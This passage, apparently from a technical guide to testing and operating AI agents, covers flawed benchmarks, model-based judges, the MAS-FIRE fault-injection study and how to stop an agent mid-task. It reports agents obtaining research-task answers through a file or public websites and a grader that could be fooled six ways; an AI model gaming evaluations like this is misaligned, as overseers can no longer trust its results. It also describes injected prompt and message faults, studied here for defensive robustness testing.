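Fixed checks can also contain mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in their customer-service benchmark, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Models scored much higher on the corrected set. A reviewer found six ways to fool Wan and colleagues' grader, even though it had passed their automatic tests. Princeton reports that agents could get the answers to its research tasks through a file or from public websites before the team blocked access to them.

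Model-based judges are cheaper than people and can handle free text. Li and colleagues used two of them to check whether their simulated customers had invented any facts. People then reviewed 120 of the judges' labels. They largely agreed when the judges had found no invented facts, but confirmed far fewer of the inventions the judges reported, so a judge like this would make a good agent look worse than it is.

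The judge's errors also make a canary slower. Suppose the judge catches 90% of bad refunds and wrongly flags 3% of good ones. True failure rates of 2% and 4% then appear as 4.7% and 6.5%, and the shop needs about 2,740 tickets per group instead of 1,140. To estimate these error rates, staff should check a random sample of the judge's decisions. The sample should include tickets where the agent refused a refund, because payment records don't show refunds that were wrongly refused.

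### Injecting faults on purpose

Some faults are too rare or too dangerous to wait for in a live system, so engineers cause them deliberately and watch what happens. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) describes this as a standard way to test a system's resilience. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) does this with agents by delaying a tool's response for about 15 seconds or sending a task to the wrong agent. For the refund agent, a good first fault to inject is the lost reply to a refund request.

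Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, went beyond delays and crashes to faults in what agents read and write. They defined 15 types, and injected them in three ways:

- They changed prompts, for example by giving an agent two conflicting roles, making the user's request vague, or telling an agent to trust everything another agent sent.
- They rewrote an agent's output on its way to a tool or another agent. This could add a false fact, remove part of the conversation, or put a wrong value in a tool call.
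- They rerouted messages, by repeating them, returning them to the sender or sending them to unrelated agents.

The tests covered three systems, each with GPT-5 and with the weaker DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT writes programs in a fixed sequence of stages, with a shared store of messages. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and one of its agents checks the answers and sends bad ones back. In Camel, which is unrelated to the CaMeL security design, two agents work together on simulated online shopping. The robustness score is the share of tasks a system still completed with the fault, out of those it completed without the fault.

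| Fault | System | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated or misdirected messages | MetaGPT | Over 93% | Over 93% |
| Plan that can't work | MetaGPT | 43.8% | 55.9% |
| False fact | MetaGPT | 23.3% | 45.3% |
| Conflicting roles | MetaGPT | 24.0% | 31.7% |
| Conflicting roles | Table-Critic | 91.1% | 79.3% |
| Told to trust another agent | MetaGPT | 0% | 0% |
| Told to trust another agent | Table-Critic | 70.6% | 6.3% |

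MetaGPT handled the message faults well because ordinary code removed duplicates and filtered messages by role. Prompt changes did the most damage, which is a good reason to put edited instructions through a canary release. In Table-Critic, the agent meant to catch mistakes followed an instruction to trust another agent when it ran on GPT-5, but often ignored that instruction and checked anyway when it ran on DeepSeek-V3. Faulty instructions therefore do more harm when a model follows instructions more closely.

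Jia and colleagues conclude that designs with a checking loop are more robust than fixed sequences. This is plausible, but each system did a different kind of task, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the design from the effect of the task. They also ran each task only once per condition. Some tasks that succeeded the first time would have failed on a second run without any fault, particularly in Camel, which completed only 33% to 38% of its tasks normally. The scores therefore probably exaggerate the damage from faults, and repeating the fault-free runs would have shown by how much.

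### Stopping an agent in the middle of a task

Agents seldom stop on their own when a task is going wrong. Wan and colleagues gave agents one tool for asking questions and another for reporting that they were blocked. On the longest chains that at least one model could complete, agents used either tool in only 7 of 219 failed runs. The harness therefore needs to be able to stop a run without relying on the model to report a problem.

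Killing the harness is easy but leaves the same uncertainty as a crash, and another copy of the agent may pick up the open ticket and pay again. A safer stop works like this:

1. The harness starts no new tool calls. It has to check for a stop order before every call, because one model response can request several.
2. It cancels the tokens of the agent and its sub-agents, so that code running outside the harness loses access too.
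3. As after a crash, it finds out what happened to any request already sent. It does this with a separate credential that can only look things up.
4. It discards unsent emails, and either runs the saved compensating actions or leaves that decision to a person.
5. It marks the ticket as stopped and locks it, so that no other copy picks it up.

In an emergency, such as refunds going to an attacker's account, the shop should cancel the tokens first and sort out unfinished tickets afterwards.

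Routine updates need an orderly stop as well. When the shop updates the agent, each old copy should fail its readiness check, finish its current tickets and then shut down. Kubernetes normally allows 30 seconds for this, which is enough for a nine-second refund but not for an agent that works for hours. An agent on a long run has to save its state and later resume with the same model and instructions, or a person has to take over. The shop can test this with the stop-and-resume check it uses for crashes, repeated after every step of a run.
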